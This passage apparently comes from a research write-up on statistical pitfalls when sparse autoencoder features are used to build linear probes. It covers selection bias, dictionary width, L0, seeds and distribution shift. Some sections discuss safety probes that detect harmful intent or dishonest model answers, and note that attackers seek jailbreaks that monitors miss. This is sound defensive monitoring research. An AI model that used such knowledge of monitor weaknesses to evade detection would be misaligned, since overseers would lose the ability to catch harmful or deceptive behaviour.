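If the standard deviation comes from the 200 training prompts, a feature that fires on m of them can score at most about √m standard errors, as with standardized features under L1. It would need 18 firings to reach the bar of √(2 ln W) in the narrow dictionary and 25 in the wide one. The chance that m firings of an irrelevant feature all land on positive prompts is about 1 in 2^m, which is 1 in 16,384 for 14 firings and 1 in 1,048,576 for 20. The bar is too strict because more than 14 such firings in the narrow dictionary, or 20 in the wide one, are already hard to explain as luck.

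If the standard deviation comes from a large sample of ordinary text, the error is much larger and in the opposite direction. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000, with a value of 1, has a standard deviation of about 0.01. One firing among 100 positive prompts raises their average by 0.01, so the feature appears to separate the classes by one standard deviation. Nearly 20,000 features in the wide dictionary would fire at least once on the 200 prompts and score this high, although the normal approximation predicts that only about one feature would score above 0.74.

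*High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008) proves that ranking features by standardized difference can find every relevant one if the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features is small compared with a low power of the sample size n. The proof requires each feature's variance to stay above a fixed minimum. SAE features with 0/1 values break this condition as the dictionary widens at a constant L0, because their average variance shrinks in proportion to 1/W.

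The raw rule largely avoids false alarms from rare features, since one or two ordinary firings hardly change an average. But like an L1 penalty on 0/1 values, it also misses relevant rare features. A feature that fires on 5% of positives and no negatives has a raw difference of only 0.05. For an irrelevant feature that fires on half of all prompts, the raw difference has a standard error of 0.07, so it often scores higher by chance.

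### Why selected features do worse on new prompts

A feature is more likely to be selected if chance has exaggerated the difference it shows between the classes, so selected features tend to seem better at separating the classes in training than they really are. With 100 examples per class, a feature that truly separates the classes by 0.5 standard deviations passes the k = 1 threshold about 27% of the time in the narrow dictionary and 7% in the wide one. When it passes, it appears to separate them by an average of 0.67 standard deviations in the narrow dictionary and 0.77 in the wide one.

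The exaggeration adds up over the k features. If every feature in the dictionary is irrelevant and the probe adds up the selected ones with equal weights and the right signs, the two classes appear to be separated in training by about

2 × √(k × ln(W/k) / n₁)

standard deviations of the probe's score, where n₁ is the number of examples per class. The table gives the resulting AUC on the training set. The AUC on new prompts is 0.5 in every case.

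| Features kept | Examples per class | W = 16,384 | W = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 100 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| k = 16 | 100 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| k = 128 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| k = 1 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| k = 16 | 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| k = 128 | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The number of features kept and the number of examples matter much more than the width of the dictionary. With 100 examples per class, a 128-sparse probe can separate the training prompts perfectly using only noise.

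Cross-validation detects this only if the researcher repeats the selection inside each fold. If the researcher selects features using all the training prompts, that selection includes the held-out fold, so the fold's score is inflated too. The final test score remains unbiased as long as the researcher doesn't use the test prompts for selection. Choosing a dictionary by its test score causes a similar bias. The researcher can also select features on half of the training prompts and fit the weights on the other half. This removes the exaggeration from the weights, but it raises the threshold for selection by a factor of √2.

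More data doesn't help filter out features that are associated with the labels for the wrong reason. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset ended in a period more often. Because the association is real in the dataset, a selection rule can't filter out the feature.

### Weak features add noise

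Selecting too many features can make a probe worse even when every relevant feature is among them. Fan and Fan studied a classifier that weights each feature by its estimated mean difference, divided by its variance, and ignores correlations. For m independent features with variance 1 and n₁ examples per class, its error rate on new examples is approximately

1 − Φ( S / (2 × √(S + 2m/n₁)) )

where Φ is the normal distribution function and S is the sum of the squared true differences over the m features. An irrelevant feature adds nothing to S, but its estimated difference is never exactly zero, so it gets some weight and adds noise to the score. Each one contributes 2/n₁ to the noise term. As *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) puts it, the signal stops growing once the useful features are in, while the penalty for using all p features grows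 as √p. Fan and Fan prove that the error can approach 50% even when the classes are perfectly separable with the right weights.

In Fan and Fan's simulation, about 90 of 4,500 features were relevant, many of them weakly, and there were 30 training examples per class. Using every feature gave an error of 25.2%. Ranking the features by standardized difference and keeping the best number of them gave 1.3%, and ranking them by their true differences gave 0.2%. When they weakened the signals or added more features, the error with all features rose toward 50%.

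Selection makes each irrelevant feature more harmful, because the irrelevant features that are selected have the largest chance differences between the classes and therefore get the largest weights. The next table uses a version of the formula that accounts for this. It assumes 100 examples per class and 10 relevant features, all of them selected, that each separate the classes by one standard deviation.

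| Features used | Error, W = 16,384 | Error, W = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 6% |
| 16 | 7% | 8% |
| 128 | 19% | 24% |
| All | 39% | 49% |

If the 118 extra features in the third row were picked at random, the error would be only 8%. Width hardly matters when k is close to the number of relevant features. It matters more when k is too large, because the extra features selected from a wider dictionary have larger chance differences.

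Fan and Fan choose the number of features by maximizing S²/(S + 2m/n₁), estimated from the training data with an adjustment for correlations. In their simulation, this method selected 30 features on average, with an error of 1.5%. The same expression shows that when the accumulated noise is small, adding a feature helps if its true difference is more than about one standard error, or 0.14 standard deviations with 100 examples per class. But to stand out from the irrelevant features in a large dictionary, a feature needs a difference of four or five standard errors. Features between these limits would improve the probe if someone could find them, but a wider dictionary makes them slightly harder to identify.

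Real probes do better at large k than these calculations suggest. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, with up to 1,024 training examples and a dictionary of 131,072 features, AUC rose with k on almost all tasks, up to 512, the largest value they plotted. Their tuned L1 penalty can drop features selected by luck, which Fan and Fan's classifier can't do. Many concepts also seem to be spread over a large number of features. Similarly, when Gurnee and colleagues used neurons to detect false statements, sparse probes did poorly, and performance kept improving until about k = 1,024, where accuracy reached 90% in the best layer.

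### How splitting changes the right k

The best number of features, k, depends on how the dictionary divides the concept among its features. In the dictionary of 131,072 features, Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.999. The best single feature for deciding whether a named person was an actor reached only 0.83.

Feature splitting raises the k that a concept needs. Suppose again that a broad feature in a narrow dictionary fires on every positive prompt and on 30% of negatives, and that a wide dictionary splits it into 50 equally common, exclusive features that never fire on a negative. A probe that selects k of them covers a fraction k/50 of the positives, up to all of them, and ranks the rest no better than chance. The best possible AUCs are:

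| Features kept | Narrow dictionary | Wide dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| k = 16 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| k = 128 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The narrow dictionary would rank far ahead in a benchmark at k = 1 but behind in one at k = 128, and both rankings would be correct for the probes tested.

The wide dictionary's advantage at k = 128 also depends on having enough labels to find the specific features. With 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative prompts, each specific feature fires about 20 times and scores around 4.5 standard errors, above the 3.8 needed to rank in the top 128 of a million features. With 100 of each, it fires about twice and can't score much more than 1.4, so thousands of irrelevant features rank above it.

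Chanin and colleagues use this effect to detect splitting. They raise k one step at a time and count a concept as split if the F1 score jumps by more than 0.03. In one Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 features, the probe for words starting with L improved sharply from k = 1 to k = 2, while the probe for N hardly changed. They found splitting more often in sparser dictionaries.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested how much the choice of k affects comparisons between dictionaries. He trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known true features and checked whether ranking them by probe accuracy gave the same order as ranking them by true quality. He measured quality by how closely an SAE's feature directions matched the true ones. The probed concepts were either single true features or combinations of two or three, such as "A or B". The table gives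 the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order.

| Concept | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Combination of true features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

Probing for a single feature with k = 16 SAE features is too easy a test, since almost every SAE scored above 99% accuracy even though their true quality varied widely. But k = 1 is too restrictive for combinations of features, because an SAE need not have one feature that matches the whole concept. All 35 SAEs had the same width, so these results are evidence about the choice of k rather than about width.

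The disagreement also appears on a real language model. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, and their rankings on the standard probing benchmark at k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4. Part of this may be noise, since most of the benchmarks he tested barely separated the four. Changing the evaluation's random seed also changes the scores. On the standard five datasets, two scores for the same SAE can differ by up to 0.035 in accuracy at k = 1, and 0.012 at k = 5, without the difference being statistically reliable. With 113 datasets, these limits fall to 0.004 and 0.008.

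Karvonen and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, focus on k = 1 because a single feature is the easiest for a person to interpret. They note that the right k depends on the purpose. A safety probe is meant to catch harmful prompts, so results at k = 1 are a poor guide to the best dictionary width for a probe that can use a hundred features.

### Probes trained on a handful of positive examples

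Developers may have thousands of examples of normal behavior and only a few of the misbehavior they want to detect. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested probes under these conditions on two tasks. The first was detecting spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, with 1,750 negative examples. The second was detecting dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B, with 340 negatives, using a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it believes. They varied the number of positives from 1 to 150 and compared imbalanced training, which used all the negatives, with balanced training, which used only as many negatives as positives. Each result is an average over ten random seeds, on a test set with equal numbers of each class.

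The 13 probes included linear probes on activations, attention probes that learn which tokens to weigh most, and SAE probes. For Gemma, the SAE probes drew on a dictionary of 16,384 features with an L0 of 408, and used the 1,024 features with the largest raw mean differences. The strength of the L1 penalty was fixed in advance because someone with only three positive examples can't set any aside for validation.

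With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. The standard error of the difference between class means helps explain why extra negatives are useful, since it falls from 0.63 standard deviations with five examples of each class to 0.45 with five positives and 1,750 negatives. It can't fall below √(1/n₊), where n₊ is the number of positives, so extra negatives can help feature selection at most as much as doubling both classes in a balanced training set.

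These averages cover the best probes of any type, so they don't measure the benefit for SAE probes specifically. Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried SAE probes on Gemma with a dictionary of about 262,000 features, and these did worse than the ones using 16,384 features. A wider dictionary should make selection harder with so few positives, but this one also had a lower L0 (259 instead of 408), so the comparison can't separate the effects of width and L0.

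The researchers also had a language model write extra spam emails based on the 1 to 10 real ones. Across the five best probes, doubling the number of positives worked best, adding 0.026 to the AUC, and larger amounts made performance worse. The SAE probes, however, kept improving even with 10 or 20 times as many positives. This may be partly because of how their features are selected. With a single real positive, every feature active on that email looks equally promising, and keeping 1,024 features rules out few of them. Varied rewrites would make it easier to tell which of those features are associated with spam in general and which only with that email. But a human review found that some of the generated emails were very similar to each other, and near-copies would mostly repeat the original's incidental details.

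## Selection bias in comparisons between dictionaries

When a researcher scores several dictionaries on one test set and reports the best, the choice favors dictionaries that happened to do well on those prompts. Selecting features within a dictionary similarly favors those that happened to do well on the training prompts, but the test set can then be used to check whether their performance was due to chance. Once the test set has been used to choose a dictionary, no fresh data remain for that check.

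### How much too good the winner looks

Suppose 20 dictionaries give equally good probes, and the measured AUCs have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. (This is about the standard error for a probe with an AUC of 0.85 on a test set with 190 examples of each class.) The largest of 20 independent standard normal values averages 1.87, so the highest measured AUC exceeds the true value by 1.87 × 0.02 = 0.037 on average.

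| Dictionaries compared | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 0.050 |

Reporting only the best score at each width distorts the comparison if some widths have more candidates than others. If a study tries six values of L0 at one width and two at another, the extra candidates give the first width an advantage of 0.014.

Using the same test prompts for every dictionary reduces the inflation. Unusually easy prompts raise all the scores together, so this shared error doesn't affect which dictionary scores highest. If the errors of any two dictionaries have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.8 reduces an inflation of 0.037 to 0.017. The inflation is also smaller when one dictionary really is much better than the rest, because luck then rarely changes which one scores highest.

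Averaging over many tasks helps more, if the researcher picks one dictionary for all of them. Over 113 tasks with independent errors, the average AUC has an error of about 0.002, and the best of 20 averages is less than 0.004 too high. Picking the best dictionary separately for each task inflates the average by the full 0.037, however many tasks there are. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) selects layers in this way. It trains k-sparse probes at every layer of a language model and reports, for each task, the layer with the highest test AUC. The rest of its procedure is careful, ranking features on the training set and choosing penalties on a validation set. It also applies the same procedure to the neurons and the learned features it compares, so much of the inflation should cancel, but whichever kind has scores that vary more between layers still has an advantage.

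Counting wins favors methods whose scores vary more, for the same reason. Suppose five dictionaries have the same average AUC over many tasks, but the standard deviation of the scores is 0.01 for four of them and 0.03 for the fifth. If the scores are independent, the fifth dictionary wins 37% of the tasks and the others win about 16% each. The fifth also comes last on 37% of the tasks, but a count of wins ignores this. A wide dictionary's scores could easily be the more variable ones, since it may have an exact feature for one concept and split another across fifty features. The average difference in AUC doesn't have this problem, and neither does a count of wins between two methods if their errors are symmetric.

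### Leakage before cross-validation

Selecting features before splitting the data inflates a cross-validated score. The classic demonstration comes from cancer research, where studies had a few dozen tissue samples and thousands of genes. In *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) reanalyzed two published datasets, with 62 and 72 samples. Earlier results had suggested that a handful of genes could classify tissue with almost no error. When Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the gene selection inside each fold, the cross-validated error for small sets of genes was no longer zero.

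The effect can be much larger for a probe on a wide dictionary. The earlier example had 100 prompts per class and only irrelevant features. A feature with a large chance difference between the classes over all the prompts has, on average, the same difference in each fold. A 16-sparse probe whose features were selected using all the prompts therefore scores about as well on the held-out folds as on its training data, with an AUC of about 0.92 for 16,384 features and 0.97 for 1,048,576. The true AUC is 0.5 in both cases, so leakage accounts for both high scores and for the wider dictionary's apparent advantage.

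Delisle and Tan avoid this in their probing tests. They remove duplicate texts, including test texts that also appear in training, and choose the penalty by five-fold cross-validation, repeating feature selection and standardization on each training fold. They then refit the probe on the whole training set and score it on a separate test set. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) takes the simpler precaution of selecting features only on the training split. Its one-feature test uses the size of the feature's activation as the score instead of fitting a classifier, which leaves less room for overfitting.

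### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues designed a test that chooses probes using only the information a practitioner would have. They call it the "quiver of arrows", where each arrow is a probing method. They train every method in the quiver, pick the one with the highest validation AUC and record its test AUC. Then they add SAE probes to the quiver and repeat the process. The change in test AUC measures the benefit of having SAE probes as an option. An SAE probe that does best on the test set by luck doesn't affect the result unless it also has the highest validation AUC.

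The baselines were five methods that work directly on activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The team tried ten settings of each. The SAE methods were k-sparse probes with k = 16 and k = 128 on dictionaries of about 16 thousand, 131 thousand and 1 million features.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. The team also varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positives from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any setting, although they had the best validation score on as many as 40 tasks. Tests on Llama 3.1 8B, with a single dictionary of 128 thousand features, gave the same overall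 result.

In a post about the work, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels recall that when they took the highest test AUC, SAE probes at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. When they chose by validation AUC instead, they could not reliably tell which method was better, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably due to chance.

A weak baseline can similarly make sparse autoencoder probes look better than they are, even without any selection. Probes on the last token's features beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking the maximum of each feature over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when the team added a baseline that learns how to weight the tokens and used validation data to choose between last-token and multi-token versions of each method.

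Kantamneni and colleagues note that their test may put SAEs at a disadvantage, because each additional SAE probe is another chance to overfit. Suppose a dense probe has a true AUC of 0.85, six SAE probes each have 0.84, and each validation score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.012, besides any error the scores share. A single SAE probe would beat the dense probe on validation 28% of the time. At least one of the six would do so 64% of the time, and choosing it would lower test AUC by 0.01. Some of the slight drop across the 113 tasks could therefore come from the number of SAE probes. But this can't explain the whole negative result, because the best SAE probe also did worse than the best baseline when the team compared the two directly.

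The test has other limits. It needs validation data that resemble the test data, so the team did not use it for experiments with deliberately wrong training labels. With very few examples, several methods often reach a perfect validation AUC, and the team broke such ties in favor of SAE probes, taking the narrowest dictionary first. This rule mostly determines how often an SAE probe or a particular width was selected in those cases. The team also acknowledges that choosing k and the default SAE from average test AUCs slightly leaked test data. By the calculation above, this should add very little inflation because the averages cover so many tasks.

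Finally, the published results measure what SAE probes add as a group, so they provide little evidence about the effect of width. To test width, a researcher could add probes from a narrow dictionary to one copy of the set of baseline methods, and the same number of probes from a wide dictionary to another copy.

### Width and L0 change together

Even a perfectly clean test set can't separate two properties that differ between the same two dictionaries. Delisle and Tan measured L0 for 44 released SAEs on the same text. Some examples, with rounded values:

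| Collection | Model and layer | L0, narrower dictionary | L0, wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 35 and 127 (16k features) | 58 and 110 (128k) |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 22 and 61 (16k) | 21 and 60 (64k) |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 32 (32k) | 35 (128k) |
| OpenAI | GPT-2, layer 8 | 32 (32k) | 32 (128k) |

The last three collections allow a nearly clean comparison of widths. For Gemma 2 9B, the wide dictionary has a higher L0 than the narrow one when the sparser dictionary at each width is used, but a lower L0 when the denser ones are used. The researcher's choice of pair could therefore affect which width appears better.

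L0 alone has a large effect on probe performance. *Sparse but Wrong* kept the width at 32,768 features, varied L0, and scored k-sparse probes on more than 100 tasks. For the layers it tested in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, probe performance peaked at an L0 of around 200. At the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, average F1 with k = 16 ranged from roughly 0.78 to 0.84 as L0 changed. A difference of that size could easily hide an effect of width or be mistaken for one.

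An experiment with artificial data shows how a low L0 distorts the features an SAE learns. The data have five true features, with two active on average, and one of the five tends to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovers all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the learned features for the other four each include a component of the one they occur with. If that feature instead tends to be absent when the others are present, the component is negative. A probe on any of these four learned features then responds partly to something other than its concept.

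Comparing dictionaries at a single matched L0 isn't enough, because the best L0 may depend on width. In another artificial dataset, with 50 true features, the right L0 was 11 for a full-sized dictionary and 7.6 for one with only 25 features. According to the paper, the same should hold for real SAEs, so an L0 of 50 might be fair to a narrow dictionary and much too sparse for a wide one. Researchers therefore need to compare widths at several matched L0s to see whether the ranking changes.

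Reconstruction error can't show which L0 is right. When L0 was set to 5 in the dataset where 11 is correct, a trained SAE that mixed features had a squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. *Sparse but Wrong* instead proposes measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which rises when features mix. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the correct L0, and in real models its sharp rise at low L0 began near the point where probing performance peaked. The measure requires no labels, so it doesn't use up test data. But its minimum is often broad, and the paper recommends it mainly for ruling out values of L0 that are clearly too low.

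### Training length, silent features and seeds

Released dictionaries of different widths have often seen different amounts of training text, and it isn't obvious what an equal amount would be. At a fixed L0, the number of times an average feature fires during training is

tokens × L0 / W

Gemma Scope trained its million-feature dictionaries on four times as much text as its 16-thousand-feature ones, but that was only a sixteenth as much text per feature. With an L0 of 100, an average feature fired about 24 million times during training in the narrow dictionary and 1.5 million times in the wide one. If the wide dictionary makes worse probes, the cause may be too little training rather than its width. A researcher who trains the dictionaries can save copies during training and check whether the wide one's probing scores are still rising when training ends.

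Nominal width is misleading because it includes silent features. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary was nominally 34 times as wide as their smallest but had only about 12 times as many working features.

The random seed used in training also affects an SAE's features and probing accuracy. Delisle and Tan found that between 44% and 68% of the features in one run had a close match in a run with a different seed, depending on the language model. Leask and colleagues' figure of 94% for dictionaries of equal width shows that this share also depends on the setup. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average one-feature probing accuracy of 0.721 for one SAE design, with a standard deviation of 0.026 over three seeds. A gap of 0.05 between two single runs would therefore not be unusual.

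Chanin tested whether such noise can change which variant scores best. He trained each of his four Matryoshka variants three times, with different seeds, and scored them on 34 measures. On nine of these, including two probing scores, the best variant was different for each seed. Only seven measures showed differences between variants that chance could not easily explain. These included the 113-task benchmark at k = 1 and k = 5, but not at k = 16. The variants were similar designs, and a 64-fold difference in width might be easier to detect. Even so, a study with one dictionary per width can't separate the effect of width from random variation between training runs.

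### Random dictionaries as controls

A wide dictionary has so many features that some would match a concept by chance, even if the dictionary had learned nothing in training. To measure this, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts frozen at random values or kept close to them. In one version, the decoder directions are random and frozen. In another, the decoder directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, the encoder directions are random and frozen, and only the thresholds and decoder are learned. The table gives probing accuracy for one SAE design with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

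| Dictionary | One feature | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 |
| Random decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.659 | 0.723 |
| Random encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen versions match fully trained SAEs on standard benchmarks, and that a dictionary's size alone can inflate probing scores. The evidence for a match is weaker than this suggests, because the fully trained SAEs were significantly better at one-feature probing in 21 of 30 comparisons across two language models. The random encoder is the most relevant control, since a probe uses only the encoder's output, and it scores 0.08 lower than the fully trained SAEs with one feature and 0.12 lower with five. Still, random features score well above 0.5, the score expected from guessing and the one many readers would compare an SAE probe with.

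A random direction that happens to point toward a concept still does so on new prompts, so a clean test set does not remove this advantage as it removes the luck that inflates the score of the best-scoring feature. Among W random directions in d dimensions, the closest to a given concept has a cosine similarity of about √(2 ln W / d). For Gemma 2 2B, where d is 2,304, this is 0.092 with 16,384 features and 0.110 with 1,048,576. A wider dictionary can therefore improve a k-sparse probe slightly without having learned any better concepts. Korznikov and colleagues used one width per language model, so they did not measure this gain. To measure it, a study of width needs a random dictionary at every width it tests.

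Delisle and Tan used two simpler controls. For Gemma 2 2B, probes on 20 selected features averaged 80.5% accuracy over four tasks, some with more than two classes. Probes on 20 randomly chosen features averaged 48.3%, and a dense probe reached 86.0%. The selected features clearly carry information about the labels, but the dense probe is the better choice if only accuracy matters.

### A fair comparison of widths

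These problems suggest a procedure for comparing widths:

1. Train dictionaries of each width on the same layer and the same text, with several seeds and at several matched values of L0. Record how many features ever fire, and check that longer training would not change the result.
2. Split the labelled prompts for each task into five outer folds, the same for every dictionary, and keep duplicates and close paraphrases in the same fold.
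3. For each outer fold, use only the other four to choose the penalty and k, separately for each dictionary. Do this by a second, inner cross-validation that repeats feature selection and rescaling every time.
4. Refit the chosen probe on those four folds and score it once on the outer fold.
5. Put a dense probe and a random dictionary of each width through the same steps.
6. Subtract the narrow dictionary's AUC from the wide one's on each task, and report the average difference with a confidence interval.

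Steps 2 to 4 are nested cross-validation. With five inner folds, ten penalties and four values of k, each dictionary needs about 1,000 probe fits per task. This is practical because the language model and the SAE process each prompt only once. If the researcher also wants to recommend the best combination of width and L0, that choice belongs in the inner loop too, so that the outer-fold scores reflect the whole selection process.

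Comparing dictionaries within each task makes the confidence interval much narrower, because it removes the variation from tasks that are hard for every dictionary. Suppose AUC has a standard deviation of 0.12 across tasks, but the difference in AUC between two widths has a standard deviation of only 0.03. Over 113 tasks, the 95% interval for the average difference is about ±0.006. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give ±0.031, which is too wide to detect most plausible effects of width.

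Adding more tasks doesn't average out the random variation between training runs, because all the tasks use the same dictionary at each width. Suppose a dictionary's average AUC varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.003. With one run per width, this alone adds an uncertainty of about ±0.008 to the difference between widths, more than the tasks contribute. Five runs per width reduce it to about ±0.004. The interval should therefore come from resampling seeds as well as tasks. Delisle and Tan used a similar design to compare two ways of training SAEs of equal width, with five seeds for each and intervals from resampling test examples. The interval excluded zero for only two of eight language models, and the larger of those two differences was 0.95 percentage points.

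Researchers who rely on public dictionaries usually have only one training run at each width. They can partly make up for the lack of multiple seeds by repeating the comparison at several layers and in several language models, since each layer has its own independently trained dictionaries. If the wider dictionary performs better at one layer and worse at the next, they have little reason to attribute either result to width.

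## Width and performance on new kinds of input

The best dictionary width for a safety probe can differ between prompts like those in training and unfamiliar ones. A test set shows which width works better on prompts like those in training, but safety probes also have to handle unfamiliar prompts, because people who attack a model look for requests that its monitors miss.

### Noise, spurious correlations and signal

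Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested SAE probes for harmful intent at Google DeepMind in 2025. They distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise is specific to the training examples. A spurious correlation predicts the concept in new examples from the same source, but not in data from other sources. True signal predicts the concept in both.

An early version of their own dataset contained a spurious correlation. The harmful prompts came from one public collection and the harmless ones from another, and only the harmless collection contained questions. As a result, one of the features that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks.

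A probe that has learned noise does badly on a test set from the same two collections, but one that has learned to look for question marks does well because the test prompts have the same punctuation. Using a larger test set only makes that misleading score more precise. Tuning the penalty and repeating feature selection inside each fold also protect only against noise, as long as all the prompts come from the same sources.

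### When more features help under shift

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the rule connecting inputs to labels unchanged. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, calculated its effect on test error. For least squares with p variables and n examples, where p is well below n, noise in the labels adds

σ² × p/(n − p − 1) × (average of r_i/λ_i)

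to the error. Here λ_i is the variance of the training inputs along their ith principal direction, and r_i is the variance of the new inputs along the same direction. Without a shift every ratio is 1, which gives the earlier formula for variance.

A feature that was rare in training can have a much larger variance on new inputs. Suppose a 0/1 feature fires on 1 in 1,000 training prompts and on 1 in 10 attack prompts. Its variance rises from about 0.001 to 0.09, so an error in its weight counts 90 times as much on the attacks. Tripuraneni and colleagues call a shift hard if it moves variance toward directions that varied little in training, as this one does.

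Their main results concern random nonlinear features. When these features outnumber the examples and there is no regularization penalty, adding more never increases the error on shifted inputs or the gap in error between a harder shift and an easier one, provided the shift doesn't change the overall scale of the inputs. As the number of features varies, the error on shifted inputs is a linear function of the error on ordinary inputs. For hard shifts the slope is at least 1, so any improvement on ordinary inputs comes with at least as large an improvement on shifted ones.

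When Tripuraneni and colleagues tuned an L2 penalty on unshifted data, the error under hard shifts still rose and then fell as they added features. Tuning the penalty on the shifted data removed this peak. The two choices of penalty converge as the number of features becomes very large.

The proofs assume Gaussian inputs and a linear labelling rule whose true weights are spread randomly over all directions. A random ReLU feature fires on about half of all inputs, so the training set contains many examples of every feature firing. But most features in a million-feature SAE may never fire on the training prompts, which makes the guarantee a poor fit for an SAE of that size.

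### When more features strengthen a spurious correlation

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that more features had the opposite effect. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background, water or land, usually matches the bird. They ran each picture through a fixed image network, computed up to 10,000 random ReLU features of the output, and trained an unregularized logistic regression on them. They gave exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, more weight in the training loss to make up for their rarity.

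The worst-group error, which is the error on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, was lowest with 90 random features, at 26.6%. Models with enough features to classify every training picture correctly had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, although their average error was lower. In a second task, where hair color was correlated with gender, widening a neural network raised the worst-group error from 25.6% to more than 60%.

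A model with enough features can fit the training set by relying on the background and memorizing the few exceptions, or by relying on the bird and memorizing every picture where the bird is hard to identify. Memorizing an example requires larger weights. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights for a given margin, so it usually relies on whichever pattern leaves fewer examples to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues proved that the worst-group error can be at least 2/3 with enough pure-noise features, while a model without them stays below 1/4. The proof requires at least 2,000 ordinary examples per exception and a spurious feature much less noisy than the true one. In simulations with only nine ordinary examples per exception, the worst-group error still rose from 28.5% to about 55%.

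The noise features in the proof play the same role as an SAE's private features, which each fire on only one training prompt. This allows a rough estimate of the effect of width. Suppose there are 1,000 training prompts labeled +1 or −1, and every dictionary contains the same two useful features, which also take values of +1 or −1. A feature for harmful intent matches the label on 80% of prompts, a formatting feature matches it on 95%, and their errors are independent. Giving a weight of 19 to each of the 50 prompts with misleading formatting balances them against the other 950.

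Because private features can absorb part of a prompt's error, they reduce its effective weight in training. With an L2 penalty of λ and private features whose squared values sum to c², the weight falls from v to

v / (1 + v × c²/λ)

The reduction is greatest for prompts with large weights, so it undoes the rebalancing. The table uses λ = 10 and the firing rates assumed earlier for 1,000 prompts.

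| Width | Private features per prompt | Effective weight of an exception, relative to other prompts | Probe weight on intent | Probe weight on formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 131,072 | 47 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 1,048,576 | 90 | 1.1 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The probe on the narrow dictionary relies on the intent feature and misclassifies 20% of ordinary test prompts. The probes on the two wider dictionaries rely on the formatting feature and misclassify only 5%. On prompts with misleading formatting, the narrow probe's error rate is still 20%, but the wider ones get every prompt wrong. Someone who chose a dictionary by its probe's error rate on ordinary prompts would therefore choose one of the wider two.

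A stronger penalty can prevent the failure. With λ = 1,000, the widest dictionary's probe has a weight of 0.30 on intent and 0.19 on formatting. But someone tuning the penalty on ordinary validation data would reject this value, because it raises ordinary error from 5% to 20%. Sagawa and colleagues observed the same conflict in their overparameterized models, where stronger regularization improved worst-group error but worsened average error.

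For the large models, discarding ordinary examples until the groups were equal in size worked better than reweighting. It removes the correlation from the training set, so a model no longer gains anything by using the background. On the hair-color task, a large model trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%. With balanced groups, adding features lowered the worst-group error instead of raising it.

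### Which kind of shift a safety probe faces

Translating a harmful request or adding a jailbreak to it changes which features fire but not whether the request is harmful, so both are covariate shifts. A jailbreak is text meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. But Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that one linear rule gives the labels everywhere and that its true weights point in random directions. These assumptions exclude the case where a strong cue accompanies the concept in training and disappears later.

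Safety datasets often contain such cues because developers tend to take harmful prompts from one source and harmless ones from another, so the results of Sagawa and colleagues are the better guide for a probe on the whole dictionary. But their remedies require exceptions in the training set, and developers have no examples of attacks that haven't been invented yet. Neither theory applies directly to k-sparse probes, because a wider dictionary doesn't give them more weights to memorize examples with.

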